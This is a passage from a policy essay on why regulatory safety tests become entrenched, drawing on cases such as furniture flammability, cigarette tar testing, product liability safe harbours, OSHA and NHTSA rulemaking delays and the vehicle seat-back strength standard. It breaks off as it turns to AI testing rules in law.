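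CPSC had studied a national furniture standard for years without adopting one. In December 2020 Congress bypassed that process by making California's new test, TB 117-2013, a federal standard in a pandemic relief law. The standard took effect in June 2021. The statute refers to a fixed version of the California test, so later improvements in California will not change the federal one.

### Laboratories and worn-out rigs

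Although a new test can be a burden, it may be an opportunity for accredited laboratories, since they charge for testing and a new standard brings every manufacturer to them at once. *CPSC Proposes Amendment to the 16 CFR 1632 Safety Standard for Mattresses* (2020), a bulletin on the second reference cigarette from the testing company Intertek, is the kind of publicity one would expect from a business that benefits when rules change. If laboratories lobbied for new tests, they might offset lobbying by manufacturers against those tests.

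But a laboratory's income depends on how many tests its customers need, and a new rule can reduce that number. The child-seat rule was expected to cut dummy tests worth about $3.1 million a year. Where makers used outside laboratories, those laboratories would lose that income. The lap-belt tests in the old procedure would have brought in up to $5.2 million a year. A laboratory that wanted the most work would therefore have supported adopting the new bench but keeping the lap-belt tests. A change that needs expensive rigs may also help large laboratories and hurt small ones, which would divide them as a lobby.

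There is little direct evidence that laboratories influenced these rules. MGA Research Corporation, a testing company, commented on the child-seat proposal, but child-seat makers also supported a new bench, so nobody can attribute the outcome to laboratories. In California, the recorded support for the smoulder test came from the furniture, foam and textile trades.

Because test rigs wear out, a regulator could wait to change the test until no firm had to scrap a working rig, but only if all the rigs wore out together. Suppose a rig lasts ten years and a different one of ten firms replaces its rig each year. Whatever date the regulator chooses, most firms will own a rig with years of use left. If the regulator accepts either test for ten years, each firm can buy the new rig when its old one fails. But a firm whose product does better on the old test will buy another old rig unless the regulator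 sets an end date for that test.

The equipment in these three cases was a $9,300 bench, a $200 enclosure and some cigarettes, so waiting for it to wear out would have saved almost nothing. The cases are therefore poor evidence about tests that need a large fire furnace or a crash hall, where the cost of re-equipping could be decisive. The cigarette case is also a check on the idea that worn-out equipment brings change. Laboratories burn up cigarettes in every test, much as an AI developer pays again for each run of an evaluation. In 2008 the laboratories had no durable stock to protect, but CPSC still chose to have the old cigarette remade.

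## Liability protection for products that pass

A maker may defend an old test if passing it protects the maker in court, even if its test rig cost almost nothing. A safe harbour is a rule that wholly or partly shields a firm from liability because it met a stated requirement. A firm with a safe harbour has little to gain from making its product safer than the test requires, and it may lose something if the test changes. The strength of this argument depends on how much protection passing gives, which varies widely between laws.

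### What a pass can do in a lawsuit

Suppose a customer knocks over a kettle that passed the ten-fall test, gets scalded and sues the maker. The pass can affect her claim in one of four ways.

| Effect of the pass | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| Bar | The judge dismisses it, however dangerous the kettle was |
| Presumption of safety | The customer loses unless she proves, for example, that the test was inadequate or that a careful maker would have done more |
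| Evidence | The jury hears about the pass and gives it whatever weight it likes |
| No effect | The pass is irrelevant, for example because this kettle left the factory with a cracked spout that the tested kettles did not have |

The maker could fit a lid lock for $1 million a year, which would prevent scalds that cost customers $4 million a year. The lock is worth fitting, but it saves the maker money only if the maker would otherwise pay customers more than $1 million a year for those scalds. Suppose that customers would recover $3 million if the pass had no effect, $2 million if it were evidence, $0.8 million if it created a presumption, and nothing if it barred their claims. The maker would then save money by fitting the lock in the first two cases and by leaving it off in the last two.

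Now the regulator proposes a better test that only a kettle with the lock can pass. A maker that already fits the lock has little reason to object, and may welcome a rule that makes its competitors fit one too. A maker protected by a bar would have to spend $1 million a year to keep protection it already has, so it will oppose the new test. With a presumption, the change costs the maker $0.2 million a year, so it has less reason to object. In this example, a maker opposes the better test if customers recover less than a quarter of their losses.

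Weak protection can also discourage improvement. If a maker puts the lock on its expensive kettle, people who bought its cheap one can argue that the lock was feasible. If it runs a stricter test in its own laboratory, the customers' lawyers may obtain the results. And when a regulator replaces a test, it usually has to explain what was wrong with the old one, which helps anyone suing over kettles already sold. A maker could therefore oppose a new test even if passing it would cost nothing.

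### Where the law puts a pass

American law comes closest to barring lawsuits completely for the riskiest medical devices. In 1996 a doctor inflated a balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's coronary artery to ten atmospheres, above its rated limit of eight, and it burst. Riegel and his wife sued the maker, Medtronic, under New York law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before it went on sale, and a 1976 statute forbids states to impose safety requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a state's ordinary liability law counts as such a requirement, so the Riegels could not sue over the design or label that the FDA had approved. States may still let patients sue a maker that broke FDA rules.

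This protection covers one exact version of the product. The maker has to build the device with almost no deviation from the approved specifications. It must apply to the FDA for permission to make any change that affects safety, even an improvement, and it gets no extra protection for improving the device. Makers must also report deaths and serious injuries, and the FDA can withdraw an approval in response to new information.

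Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, argued that a jury sees only the harm done by a dangerous design, because the patients the device helped are not in court. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, found it hard to believe that Congress meant to take away patients' right to sue without mentioning it, since it had passed the 1976 law after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused widespread injuries. She also quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who had written that even the most thorough regulation may fail to identify a device's problems.

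Few devices get this protection. In 2005 the FDA gave 32 devices this kind of approval and let 3,148 others onto the market because they were substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. An earlier ruling, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), lets patients sue over devices that entered by equivalence, since the FDA had not formally reviewed their safety. A full approval also differs from a pass on a codified test because it rests on a judgement about the particular device. FDA staff spend an average of 1,200 hours weighing the benefits and risks of each one, and a court that bars a claim defers to their judgement. A kettle can pass its test by leaking less than 50 millilitres in ten falls, without anyone weighing its benefits and risks.

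Some states instead give makers a legal presumption in their favor. *The Role of Federal Safety Regulations in Products Liability Actions* (Schwartz, 1988) examines these laws and similar proposals in Congress. It cites a Kansas statute that requires the injured person to prove that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions. Texas adopted a presumption in 2003 that protects a maker whose product met a mandatory federal standard governing the risk in question. The injured person can rebut it by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the maker withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's decision.

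A presumption protects an old test more strongly when the plaintiff has to prove more to overcome it. Schwartz describes a proposal by the legal scholar Richard Epstein that would let the plaintiff win by showing that the standard was clearly outdated or that regulated firms had supplied inaccurate information. A maker would then lose its protection if the test stayed in the law after it was clearly outdated. Another scholar, James Henderson, proposed requiring "clear and convincing" evidence that the standard was inadequate, which would protect a maker for longer.

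For most American products, passing a safety test is only evidence that the product is not defective. The vehicle safety act says that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". This is a saving clause, a provision that preserves people's existing right to sue, and the Consumer Product Safety Act has a similar one. Under section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that American judges often follow, a product that breaks a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the regulation addresses. If the product complies, a jury may take that into account but can still find it defective. Schwartz describes a similar rule in older cases, where judges treated a breach as negligence in itself and compliance as relevant evidence with no special weight.

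The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider the relevant safety requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. If the product broke a mandatory requirement intended to prevent the injury, the court presumes it was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. Complying with the requirements does not create a presumption that the product was safe. The maker escapes liability if obeying the law caused the defect, for example because the law required the part that hurt someone.

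### When a saving clause fails to save the suit

Two cases about seat belts and airbags show that a saving clause does not protect every claim. Alexis Geier was seriously injured when she hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord, although she was wearing her seat belts. The car had no airbag. The federal standard required makers to put passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant, in only 10 percent of their 1987 cars, and it let them choose between airbags and other devices. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that she could not sue over the missing airbag, because a jury verdict that in effect required airbags would have undone the Department of Transportation's plan. The department had deliberately sought a mix of devices and a gradual introduction. It feared that the public would reject an all-airbag rule,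 as it had rejected cars that would not start until the occupants buckled up.

In 2002, another vehicle hit the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head-on. Thanh Williamson, who was in a rear aisle seat with only a lap belt, died. Two relatives wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The 1989 version of the same standard let makers fit either kind of belt in aisle seats, and Mazda argued that it could not be liable for a choice the government had given it. In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc* (2011), all eight Supreme Court justices who took part allowed the suit. The Department had left makers the choice mainly because it thought shoulder belts in those seats would cost too much for the benefit, and it was not seeking a mix of belt types. Justice Breyer wrote that many, perhaps most, federal safety rules rest partly on a judgement about cost, and that if this were enough to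 bar lawsuits, every such rule would become a maximum standard.

Justice Thomas agreed with the result but objected to the reasoning. He argued that the text of the standard did not distinguish Geier's airbag from Williamson's belt, so the outcome depended on how strongly officials had felt about a choice they gave makers many years earlier. A maker reading the standard in 1993 could not have known which options would protect it in court. Uncertain protection gives a firm less reason to defend a rule. It also gives the firm a reason to care how an agency explains the rule, because the justices relied on the agency's stated reasons and on the position that government lawyers took later.

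### The cigarette test that the FTC accepted

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, gave cigarette makers a much narrower safe harbour. On 25 March 1966 it told the major companies that they could state their cigarettes' tar and nicotine yields without breaking the laws it enforces, provided they kept records of tests by the Cambridge Filter Method and made no claim about reduced health risks. The agency described this history in the Federal Register (2008) when it withdrew the guidance. No rule required testing, and no cigarette could fail because the test had no pass criterion. The protection applied to advertising claims, while the injury suits described above concern the product itself.

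In the test, a machine takes one two-second puff of 35 millilitres every minute until the cigarette burns down to a specified length. Smokers don't smoke this way, and those who switch to a lower-rated brand tend to take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they need, which is known as compensation. Suppose the machine draws ten puffs, or 350 millilitres, from a cigarette and collects 6 milligrams of tar. A smoker who takes fourteen 50-millilitre puffs from an identical cigarette draws 700 millilitres. If tar rises in proportion to volume, he inhales 12 milligrams, as much as the machine would collect from a cigarette with twice the rating.

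Cigarette design widened the gap between what the test machine measured and what smokers inhaled. For example, tiny holes in the filter let in air that dilutes the smoke in the machine, but a smoker's lips or fingers can cover them.

The FTC wanted uniform figures so that smokers could compare brands. It never thought that the machine imitated smokers, which no test known in 1966 could do. Most public health officials then believed that less tar meant a lower risk of lung cancer. In 2001 a panel of scientists working for the National Cancer Institute concluded that half a century of changes in cigarette design had brought no benefit to public health.

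Tobacco companies advertised their tar readings as results "by FTC Method" and sorted brands into "light" and "ultra low" according to ranges of machine-measured tar. The FTC had neither defined nor approved those terms. Its consumer alert advised smokers not to trust the numbers, while cigarette advertisements implied that the agency stood behind them. In a statement published with the withdrawal, Commissioner Jon Leibowitz cited decades-old tobacco company research indicating that lower readings did not mean lower smoke intake. The companies never presented this research to the FTC. In 2006 a federal judge found that they had known low-tar cigarettes were not less harmful.

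The guidance, which was about printing a measured number, also protected Philip Morris from a lawsuit over the word "light". Smokers in Illinois had won $10.1 billion at trial in a class action over the company's marketing of "light" cigarettes. California Healthline's *Philip Morris Wins Illinois Supreme Court Tobacco Case* reports that the state's highest court ruled for the company by four votes to two in December 2005. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris Wins Reversal of Verdict*, the Illinois fraud law did not apply to conduct that a regulator had "specifically authorized", and the majority held that the FTC had essentially authorised the reduced-tar claims.

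The FTC later told the US Supreme Court, in a different case, that it had never intended to authorise such words. Tobacco Control Laws' *Price v. Philip Morris, Inc* reports that an Illinois court then revived the smokers' suit, reasoning that the earlier ruling would have gone the other way with this evidence. Tobacco Control Laws' *Price v. Philip Morris, Inc* (2015) records that the smokers still lost, because the Illinois Supreme Court dismissed the case on procedural grounds. A regulator's silence about how firms use its test can evidently do plaintiffs serious harm, even if the regulator corrects the record later.

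### Why the withdrawal took until 2008

In 1994, the FTC and Congressman Henry Waxman requested a National Cancer Institute conference on the test method. In 1997, the FTC proposed changes that followed the conference's recommendations. The cigarette companies argued for keeping the existing test, and public health agencies also asked the FTC to wait until scientists had settled some broader questions about the ratings. In 1998, the FTC formally asked the Department of Health and Human Services to review the method, which led to the 2001 report. The FTC did not propose withdrawal until seven years after that report.

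The companies' opposition therefore explains only part of the delay. The FTC said it lacked the expertise to design a scientific test, and for years it recommended that Congress give the job to a science agency. Bills to put tobacco under the FDA appeared every year for more than a decade, and most tobacco manufacturers opposed them. The FTC left its approval of the poor method in place while it waited for a better one. In July 2008 it finally proposed to stop endorsing any method, and it withdrew its approval in November, less than five months later.

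Litigation probably hastened the decision. SCOTUSblog's *A second blow to tobacco appeal* reports that the commissioners voted 4–0 for the proposal while an appeal over "light" cigarettes was before the Supreme Court. Philip Morris had claimed in that case that the FTC required companies to disclose their readings and authorised the descriptive terms, but government lawyers told the justices that neither was true. Leibowitz complained that the industry had used the FTC's name to imply government endorsement.

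The FTC received 36 comments on its proposal, with 27 in support and seven opposed. All four major American cigarette makers opposed it. They wanted the guidance to stay until scientists approved a replacement, and argued that consumers would be confused if it disappeared after more than forty years. Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby" in which each company would choose whichever method it liked. This concern was reasonable, since a common method does prevent that. The FTC replied that it would judge future claims under the ordinary ban on deception, whichever method a company used. It also rejected disclaimers such as "results may vary" as inadequate. None of the companies objected to losing the phrase "by FTC Method".

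The cigarette test does not clearly meet the definition of an entrenched test, because in 2008 scientists still had not agreed on a better one. It resembles the fire test for floors and beams in this respect. But the legal protection lasted too long, and the FTC could remove it without having a new test. Regulators who require a product to pass a test have less freedom, because withdrawing the test may leave them with no rule.

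### Whether liability pushes firms past the test

If passing a test usually counts only as evidence in court, makers have a reason to look beyond the test, and liability would make it less likely to become entrenched. Some evidence supports this objection. By 1989 the Department of Transportation had noticed that carmakers were voluntarily fitting lap-and-shoulder belts to more and more rear seats. These belts have been compulsory on new vehicles only since 2007, according to the National Law Journal's *High court allows state suits in seat belt cases*, so some makers added them well before the law required it. Makers also build many car seats stronger than the federal test requires. In California, the threat of lawsuits over flame-retardant chemicals helped to turn furniture makers against the old foam test.

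Each of these could have other causes. Car buyers may have wanted better belts, and makers may have expected a stricter rule. Mazda still fitted a lap belt to Thanh Williamson's seat in 1993, even though the federal standard allowed the better belt and the saving clause was already law. The furniture makers faced claims about toxic chemicals, which were unrelated to whether their sofas passed a fire test.

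Protection can also exceed what the general rule suggests. Schwartz mentions a New Jersey statute that limits punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, in suits over FDA-approved products. A firm that mainly fears a ruinous award could get much of the protection it wants from such a law, though it would still be liable for ordinary damages. Jurors may also see compliance with a federal standard as a sign that the maker did enough, even though the judge tells them that it is not conclusive.

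Schwartz rejected a stronger compliance defence, partly because industry controls much of the information regulators need and because standards become obsolete. Her opponents argued that agencies compare risks better than juries do, and that firms need predictable standards. Both sides assumed that a stronger defence would shrink liability, but Schwartz cites a 1978 federal task force that found insurers reluctant to forecast any effect on jury verdicts. Insurers lose money if they misjudge claims, so their reluctance may mean that the effect was small or hard to predict. But they also had a reason not to promise savings, because customers might then expect lower premiums.

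The size of the effect remains unsettled, and an insurer's forecast is a poor substitute for data on verdicts. Verdicts alone would mislead, because lawyers may turn away people injured by a product that passed, so that only unusually strong cases reach a jury. Suppose that ten customers with similar scalds would each have sued, and that six would have won. If a new presumption leads lawyers to accept only the four best cases and three of those win, the success rate rises from 60 to 75 percent, although half as many customers recover anything. A useful study would count unfiled claims and settled cases, perhaps by comparing injuries and payments in Texas before and after 2003 with those in states that did not change their law.

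## Slow rulemaking

A regulator that has found a better test still has to amend the rule that contains the old one. In the United States this usually requires notice-and-comment rulemaking, and the new test can be years old before it binds anyone, as the child-seat bench will be. Some legal scholars believe that procedure and court review have made agency rules slow and costly to make or amend, which they call ossification. Others have counted the rules and doubt that this has happened.

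### From first notice to binding rule

The most detailed figures come from *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report on OSHA, the workplace safety agency, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. OSHA usually begins by publishing a request for information or an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which announces that it is considering a rule. Staff then meet employers and workers, and find out whether each affected industry has the technology to comply and can afford to. They visit worksites to do this, generally only with the employer's permission. If they need a survey, designing it and getting approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) takes at least a year. If the rule would place a heavy burden on many small firms, OSHA must also consult a panel of them, which takes several months. OMB then reviews the draft.

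OSHA publishes a proposal only after these steps. It then collects written comments and holds hearings, where an administrative law judge may let people cross-examine witnesses. Staff review the evidence, revise the text and send it to OMB again. Once OSHA issues the final rule, anyone it harms has sixty days to ask a court to review it.

GAO found that the 58 significant standards OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010 took an average of 93 months, or almost eight years. Only 39 of those months came after OSHA proposed the standard, so a law that shortened the comment period would save little time.

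| Decade | Standards finished | Average months, start to final rule | Average months, proposal to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |

The officials and experts GAO interviewed blamed OSHA's delays on the procedural requirements that Congress and presidents had added since 1980, along with shifting priorities and strict court review. Procedure alone doesn't seem to explain the delays, because the average time to finish a standard had been rising but fell in the 2000s. OSHA also finished fewer than half as many standards in that decade as in the one before, which could mean that it attempted fewer or that more of its attempts stalled. *GAO Chief*, an account of a congressional hearing in the trade magazine EHS Today, reports that GAO's Revae Moran said her office could not tell why OSHA took so long in some cases.

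The slowest standard, on scaffolds for construction work, took 19 years. The fastest, which updated the limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances, took 15 months, but a court later struck it down entirely. A defeat like that gives officials a reason to build a more extensive record next time, and GAO's interviewees mentioned apprehension after court defeats as another cause of delay.

These averages leave out standards that OSHA started but did not finish. For example, a silica standard that its staff had been working on since 1997 was still not final when GAO reported. Nine of the 58 finished standards had timetables set by Congress or a court, and those took about 55 months on average. The deadlines may have sped up the work, but Congress had also exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps.

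NHTSA has a poor record of meeting deadlines. Laws passed in 2012 and 2015 required it to issue 22 rules, and it had completed six by April 2022, according to GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022). The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) adds that all six were late. NHTSA (2024) told Congress that it had completed 34 of 46 mandates under the same two laws by December 2024. It evidently counts mandates differently from GAO, so the difference between the two figures does not mean that it issued 28 rules in under three years.

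NHTSA reported 37 final rules of all kinds over three years and partly credited extra money from Congress. Staffing may therefore affect the pace of rulemaking as much as procedure does. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that NHTSA had 554 active employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024.

### What "objective" demands of a test

A US vehicle safety standard, whether new or amended, must be practicable, meet the need for safety, and be stated in objective terms. "Practicable" covers both technology and cost. To show a need for safety, the agency has to connect the change to deaths or injuries it would prevent. The requirement for objective terms affects tests most, because a test consists of the measurements that have to be objective.

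The leading case is the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). NHTSA had ordered carmakers to install passive restraints, in practice airbags, in all new cars by August 1975. A car complied if the forces on a crash dummy stayed below set limits. The dummy had to meet an SAE document, J963, and the carmakers argued that two dummies built to that document could give different results.

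The judges held that NHTSA may require technology that manufacturers have not yet developed, and that the record supported its choice of airbags over belts. But they struck down the test dummy specification, J963, because it was not objective. They wrote that an objective test gives identical results when conditions are exactly duplicated, demonstrates compliance decisively through a rational procedure, and relies on instrument readings instead of opinion. J963 allowed a neck anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on the head, and its chest and head specifications were also loose. The SAE's own dummy committee had said that J963, written for research, could serve only as a guide.

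NHTSA admitted the gaps in its dummy specification but said no better one existed. It promised not to hold a failed government test against a manufacturer if differences between dummies explained the failure. The judges called this promise illusory because an official would have to decide what had caused the failure.

After this ruling, NHTSA could require an airbag that nobody had perfected, but only if the dummy used to test it was already perfected. It could not adopt a rough but more realistic test and improve it while the rule was in force. NHTSA had pointed out that the law would let it "freeze" a dummy's design with blueprints, and the judges saw this as the way to comply. However, every improvement to a dummy specified this tightly requires another amendment to the rule.

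Judge Miller, dissenting in part, thought that "objective" should mean only "measurable". He argued that Congress had treated safety standards separately from the methods of checking them, and that carmakers could help develop the methods. He noted that even the rule that a dummy's limbs must stay inside a rolling car would fail the majority's definition, because a person checks it by eye. He warned that the ruling would postpone a life-saving device indefinitely. No passive-restraint requirement took effect until the 1987 model year, though the ruling was not the only cause of the delay.

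The majority's definition protects carmakers, which have to certify their own cars. NHTSA's later defeat over the pelvic block shows that an incomplete procedure can hurt the regulator too. But Miller was right that the definition would delay better tests, since each one now has to wait until someone has made it repeatable.

The same judges did not object to frequent amendments. NHTSA published 24 notices on the airbag standard between 1969 and 1972, and the carmakers complained that the requirements kept changing. The court replied that Congress had intended this flexibility and that the carmakers had asked for nearly all the changes.

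### The seat-back test

In a rear-end crash, the front seat of the struck car pushes its occupant forward, and the occupant's weight bends the seat back rearward. If it bends too far, the occupant can slide up and out from under the seat belt, which engineers call ramping, and strike the rear of the cabin or a child sitting there. US Standard 207 limits this bending with a static test. A technician pulls rearward on the top cross-bar of the seat back's frame, and the seat back must withstand a moment of 373 newton-metres (Nm). A moment is a force multiplied by its distance from a pivot, which in this test is near the occupant's hip. If the bar is half a metre above the pivot, the technician must pull with 746 newtons, about the weight of a 76-kilogram person.

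NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Seating Systems* (2024) traces the test to SAE J879, a 1963 recommended practice that specified a moment of 480 Nm about the seat's rear attachments. The first federal rule, in February 1967, measured the moment about the hip point and set it at 373 Nm. Nobody explained the change at the time. In July 1968 the SAE revised its figure to match the government's, and neither figure has changed since.

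The separate strength requirement for seat backs mattered very little from the start, because the head-restraint standard also puts a load on the seat back. That standard, which applied to cars built after 1 January 1969, requires the restraint to withstand a rearward push of 890 newtons. Under the current version, from model year 2010, the restraint must reach at least 0.8 metres above the hip point, and the push acts 0.065 metres below its top. The seat back must therefore resist a moment of at least 654 Nm (890 × 0.735).

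| Source of the figure | Moment on the seat back |
|---|---|
| SAE J879, 1963 (about a different pivot) | 480 Nm |
| Standard 207, since 1967 | 373 Nm |
| Head-restraint standard, from 1969 | 565 Nm in effect |
| Head-restraint standard, from model year 2010 | 654 Nm in effect |
| Kenneth Saczalski's petition, 1989 | 6,330 Nm |
| Derwyn Severy's recommendation, 1969 | 11,300 Nm |

Severy, a crash researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose his figure to match the load from an average man in a severe rear-end crash. In 1976 he reported that the seats in production, including some thirty years old, were all about equally strong. He added that they easily exceeded Standard 207 but could not hold an occupant in anything more than a light impact.

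NHTSA first tried to replace the test in March 1974, after the consumer advocate Carl Nash petitioned for a crash test. In the proposed test, a moving barrier would hit the back of a stationary car with a dummy in the seat, and the seat back could rotate no more than 45 degrees. The proposal would also have merged the seat and head-restraint standards. To prepare a final rule, NHTSA paid the University of New Mexico to test rigid and yielding seats on a sled, with human cadavers. Without a head restraint, the rigid seats whipped the neck harder at low speed and worsened ramping, in which the body slides up the seat back. NHTSA considered the results inconclusive. In 1978 it listed the proposal among its low priorities and offered to drop it. Nobody commented, and it dropped the proposal in 1979.

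The second attempt lasted fifteen years. In 1989 two engineers, Saczalski and Alan Cantor, petitioned for stronger seats, and Saczalski asked NHTSA to raise the required moment to 17 times its existing level. NHTSA granted both petitions, which opened a rulemaking but did not commit the agency to issuing a rule. General Motors and Ford opposed any change, arguing that crash data showed no safety problem. Mercedes-Benz, which designed its own seats to bend less, supported an upgrade. Transport Canada submitted 23 cases of crashes in which seat backs had failed, including 11 in which occupants were thrown out. These were selected cases, so they don't show how often seats fail.

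NHTSA spent the following decade testing seats and modelling crashes. In 2003, a study it had commissioned from Johns Hopkins University suggested that seat stiffness affects the risk of whiplash. NHTSA closed the rulemaking in November 2004 without concluding that the standard should stay as it was. It said that it could not fully establish a need for stronger seats or show that they would not cause more neck injuries.

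Saczalski petitioned again in 2014 and Cantor in 2015, largely repeating their earlier requests. In November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking within two years. NHTSA published it in July 2024, about eight months late, and granted the petitions in part. It is considering a crash test and a merger of the seat and head-restraint standards. Nash had suggested the merger fifty years earlier. Congress required NHTSA to issue a final rule only if the change meets the usual three requirements, and NHTSA said in 2024 that public comments would inform "a potential rulemaking".

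Standard 207 has changed since then, but its strength test has not. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 207; Seating Systems* (2026) deleted an obsolete requirement for seats on school buses built before October 2011. The agency had proposed the deletion in May 2025 and received no comments, but it still took a year to publish the final rule.

### Whether a stronger seat is a better one

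Whether the seat-back test is entrenched depends on what would replace it. Raising the figure from 373 to 654 would cost little but would not change any seat that already meets the head-restraint rule. The higher figure might matter in court, though. In 1998 a petitioner named Hogan asked NHTSA to suspend Standard 207 because manufacturers were citing compliance with it to defend their seats against lawsuits.

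A much higher figure would change seats, but experts disagree about whether it would protect people. A seat that yields absorbs energy and lowers the force on its occupant, while a rigid seat keeps the occupant in place. Rear impacts killed about 1,300 people in American cars and light trucks in 2020. Only about 1 percent of people in rear-impact crashes where a vehicle is towed are seriously injured, and NHTSA estimates that these crashes cause some 3,800 serious or worse injuries a year. Whiplash is much more common. NHTSA roughly estimates 161,000 cases in rear impacts of all kinds, more than three-quarters of them when the struck car gains less than 20 km/h. The whiplash estimate relies on ratios from the 1980s.

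If stiffer seats prevented a tenth of the serious injuries but raised whiplash by a tenth, they would prevent 380 serious injuries and cause about 16,000 more cases of whiplash, or 42 for each serious injury avoided. If whiplash rose by only 1 percent, there would be about 4 more cases for each serious injury avoided. Most people would probably accept 4, but many would hesitate at 42. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because researchers still don't understand well how whiplash injures people.

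The evidence for the penalty is mixed. In a 1997 study that NHTSA reviews, Priya Prasad and colleagues found higher injury rates in pickup trucks than in cars at every crash speed. A pickup's cab wall leaves its seat little room to rotate, but many of the older pickups also had no head restraints, which could explain the difference. Prasad's team also found higher neck loads with stiffer seats in sled tests, though most laboratories at the time used dummies designed for frontal crashes, whose torsos do not move realistically in a rear impact.

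Tests of newer seats suggest that the conflict is less severe than it looked in 1974. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, ran 26 modern seats through a rear impact with a speed change of 36.5 km/h. Every seat held the dummy, and all 26 had also earned the Institute's top rating for whiplash protection at low speed. Supporters of a stricter rule can cite this as evidence that a seat can both hold an occupant in a faster crash and protect against whiplash, while opponents can point out that carmakers built these seats without such a rule.

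But the Institute's dummy weighed 78 kilograms. In one real crash of about the same severity, the 141-kilogram driver of a 2008 car slid off his collapsed seat, hit the rear seat and suffered critical head and neck injuries. His 68-kilogram passenger had no recorded injury. NHTSA cautions that such injuries are very rare and that a car's two front seats may differ in structure.

A crash test with a dummy is probably the best candidate to replace the 373 Nm test. NHTSA proposed one in 1974, and another standard already uses a moving barrier to check for fuel leaks after a rear impact, so the apparatus exists. General Motors also developed a static test, in which a dummy presses into the seat back, and published its design targets. The company warned that raising the 373 figure alone would not produce a good seat. Regulators still have not agreed on the dummy, the crash speed or the injury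 limits, and the 1972 ruling does not let NHTSA settle those details later. Because the better test is only partly known and its benefit is uncertain, the evidence does not establish that the 373 Nm test is entrenched.

There is still a strong case for blaming inertia. NHTSA dropped the 1974 proposal without a court order, because it ranked low among the agency's priorities. In 2024 the agency was still citing a lack of knowledge, after decades of deciding which seat research to fund. Procedure also favors the old number. The 1967 rule set 373 Nm without giving a reason, but NHTSA has to justify any other figure with evidence on injuries and cost, so 373 Nm stays while that evidence is uncertain.

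But the rulemaking procedure did not stop NHTSA from changing related tests. It proposed a tougher rear crash test for fuel systems in November 2000 and adopted it in December 2003. It proposed a stricter head-restraint standard in January 2001 and adopted it in December 2004, a month after it abandoned its seat-back amendment. For head restraints it could estimate the benefit, about 17,000 fewer whiplash injuries a year. NHTSA considered all three amendments under the same law and in the same years, so uncertainty about the benefit is a better explanation than the number of procedural steps for why it abandoned the third.

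### Whether rulemaking has ossified

The best-known version of the ossification claim comes from law professor Thomas McGarity's 1992 article, *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. He argued that strict court review and layers of required analysis discourage agencies from writing new rules and from reopening old ones, since a reopened rule must go through the same analysis and review again. Agencies, he said, turn to informal guidance instead. He drew his evidence from particular agencies and did not measure how long rules took across the government.

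*The Struggle for Auto Safety*, a 1990 book by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, tells a similar story about one agency. In their account, NHTSA issued many standards in its first years, lost in court, and then retreated to ordering recalls, which judges upheld more readily. The 1972 dummy ruling was one of those defeats. The 24 notices in three years fit the early part of this account, and the long silences on seat backs fit the later part. But we can't separate the effect of the courts from that of politics using one agency's history, because NHTSA also faced a public backlash against cars that would not start without buckled belts, and presidents who wanted fewer rules.

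Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee looked for the effect in larger datasets. Their 2012 article, *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examined how many rules the Department of the Interior issued from 1950 to 1990 and how quickly, and found only mixed and fairly weak evidence of a serious or widespread problem. An earlier article of theirs, on federal rules from 1983 to 2006, found that procedural requirements did not generally keep agencies from acting, or from acting in reasonable time. These studies are better evidence than anecdotes about whether agencies as a whole have slowed down, but they are weaker evidence about test procedures, because most federal rules don't require anything like years of sled tests. Interior, for example, issues many routine rules, such as those that set hunting seasons.

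*Dynamic Rulemaking*, a 2017 article by Wendy Wagner and three co-authors, tracked 183 rules after three federal agencies issued them and found 462 later revisions, about two and a half per rule. Agencies made many of these revisions without any formal duty to review the rule, often because affected groups had asked. McGarity, the scholar who did most to spread the idea of ossification, was one of the co-authors.

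A count of revisions does not show what changed, however. Suppose an agency amends the kettle rule three times, to correct a drawing, postpone a deadline and delete a clause about kettles nobody makes any more. The rule has now been revised more often than the average rule in Wagner's study, but kettles still have to pass the same ten falls. The school-bus deletion is a real amendment of this kind. Makers ask for such changes and nobody objects, while the people a better test would protect rarely petition.

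OSHA's rules cite or draw on about 200 consensus standards that the agency adopted in its early years. The law does not explicitly require OSHA to keep them up to date, and GAO found in 2012 that the vast majority had not changed since the agency adopted them.

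## AI testing rules in law, and whether legal mechanisms would freeze them

The invented kettle rule has an exact procedure, a limit of 50 millilitres and a fine. An AI law of the same kind would name the tasks a model must attempt, the harness, the scoring rule, and the score the model needs before its developer may release it. As of October 2026, none of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union does this. They require developers to assess risks but leave the choice of evaluation to the developer, an outside auditor or accepted practice.

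Only tests written into law count as entrenched, which excludes evaluations that no law requires. But these laws do fix other things, including a numerical threshold for which models they cover, and California considered giving certified models strong protection in court.

### What the laws fix

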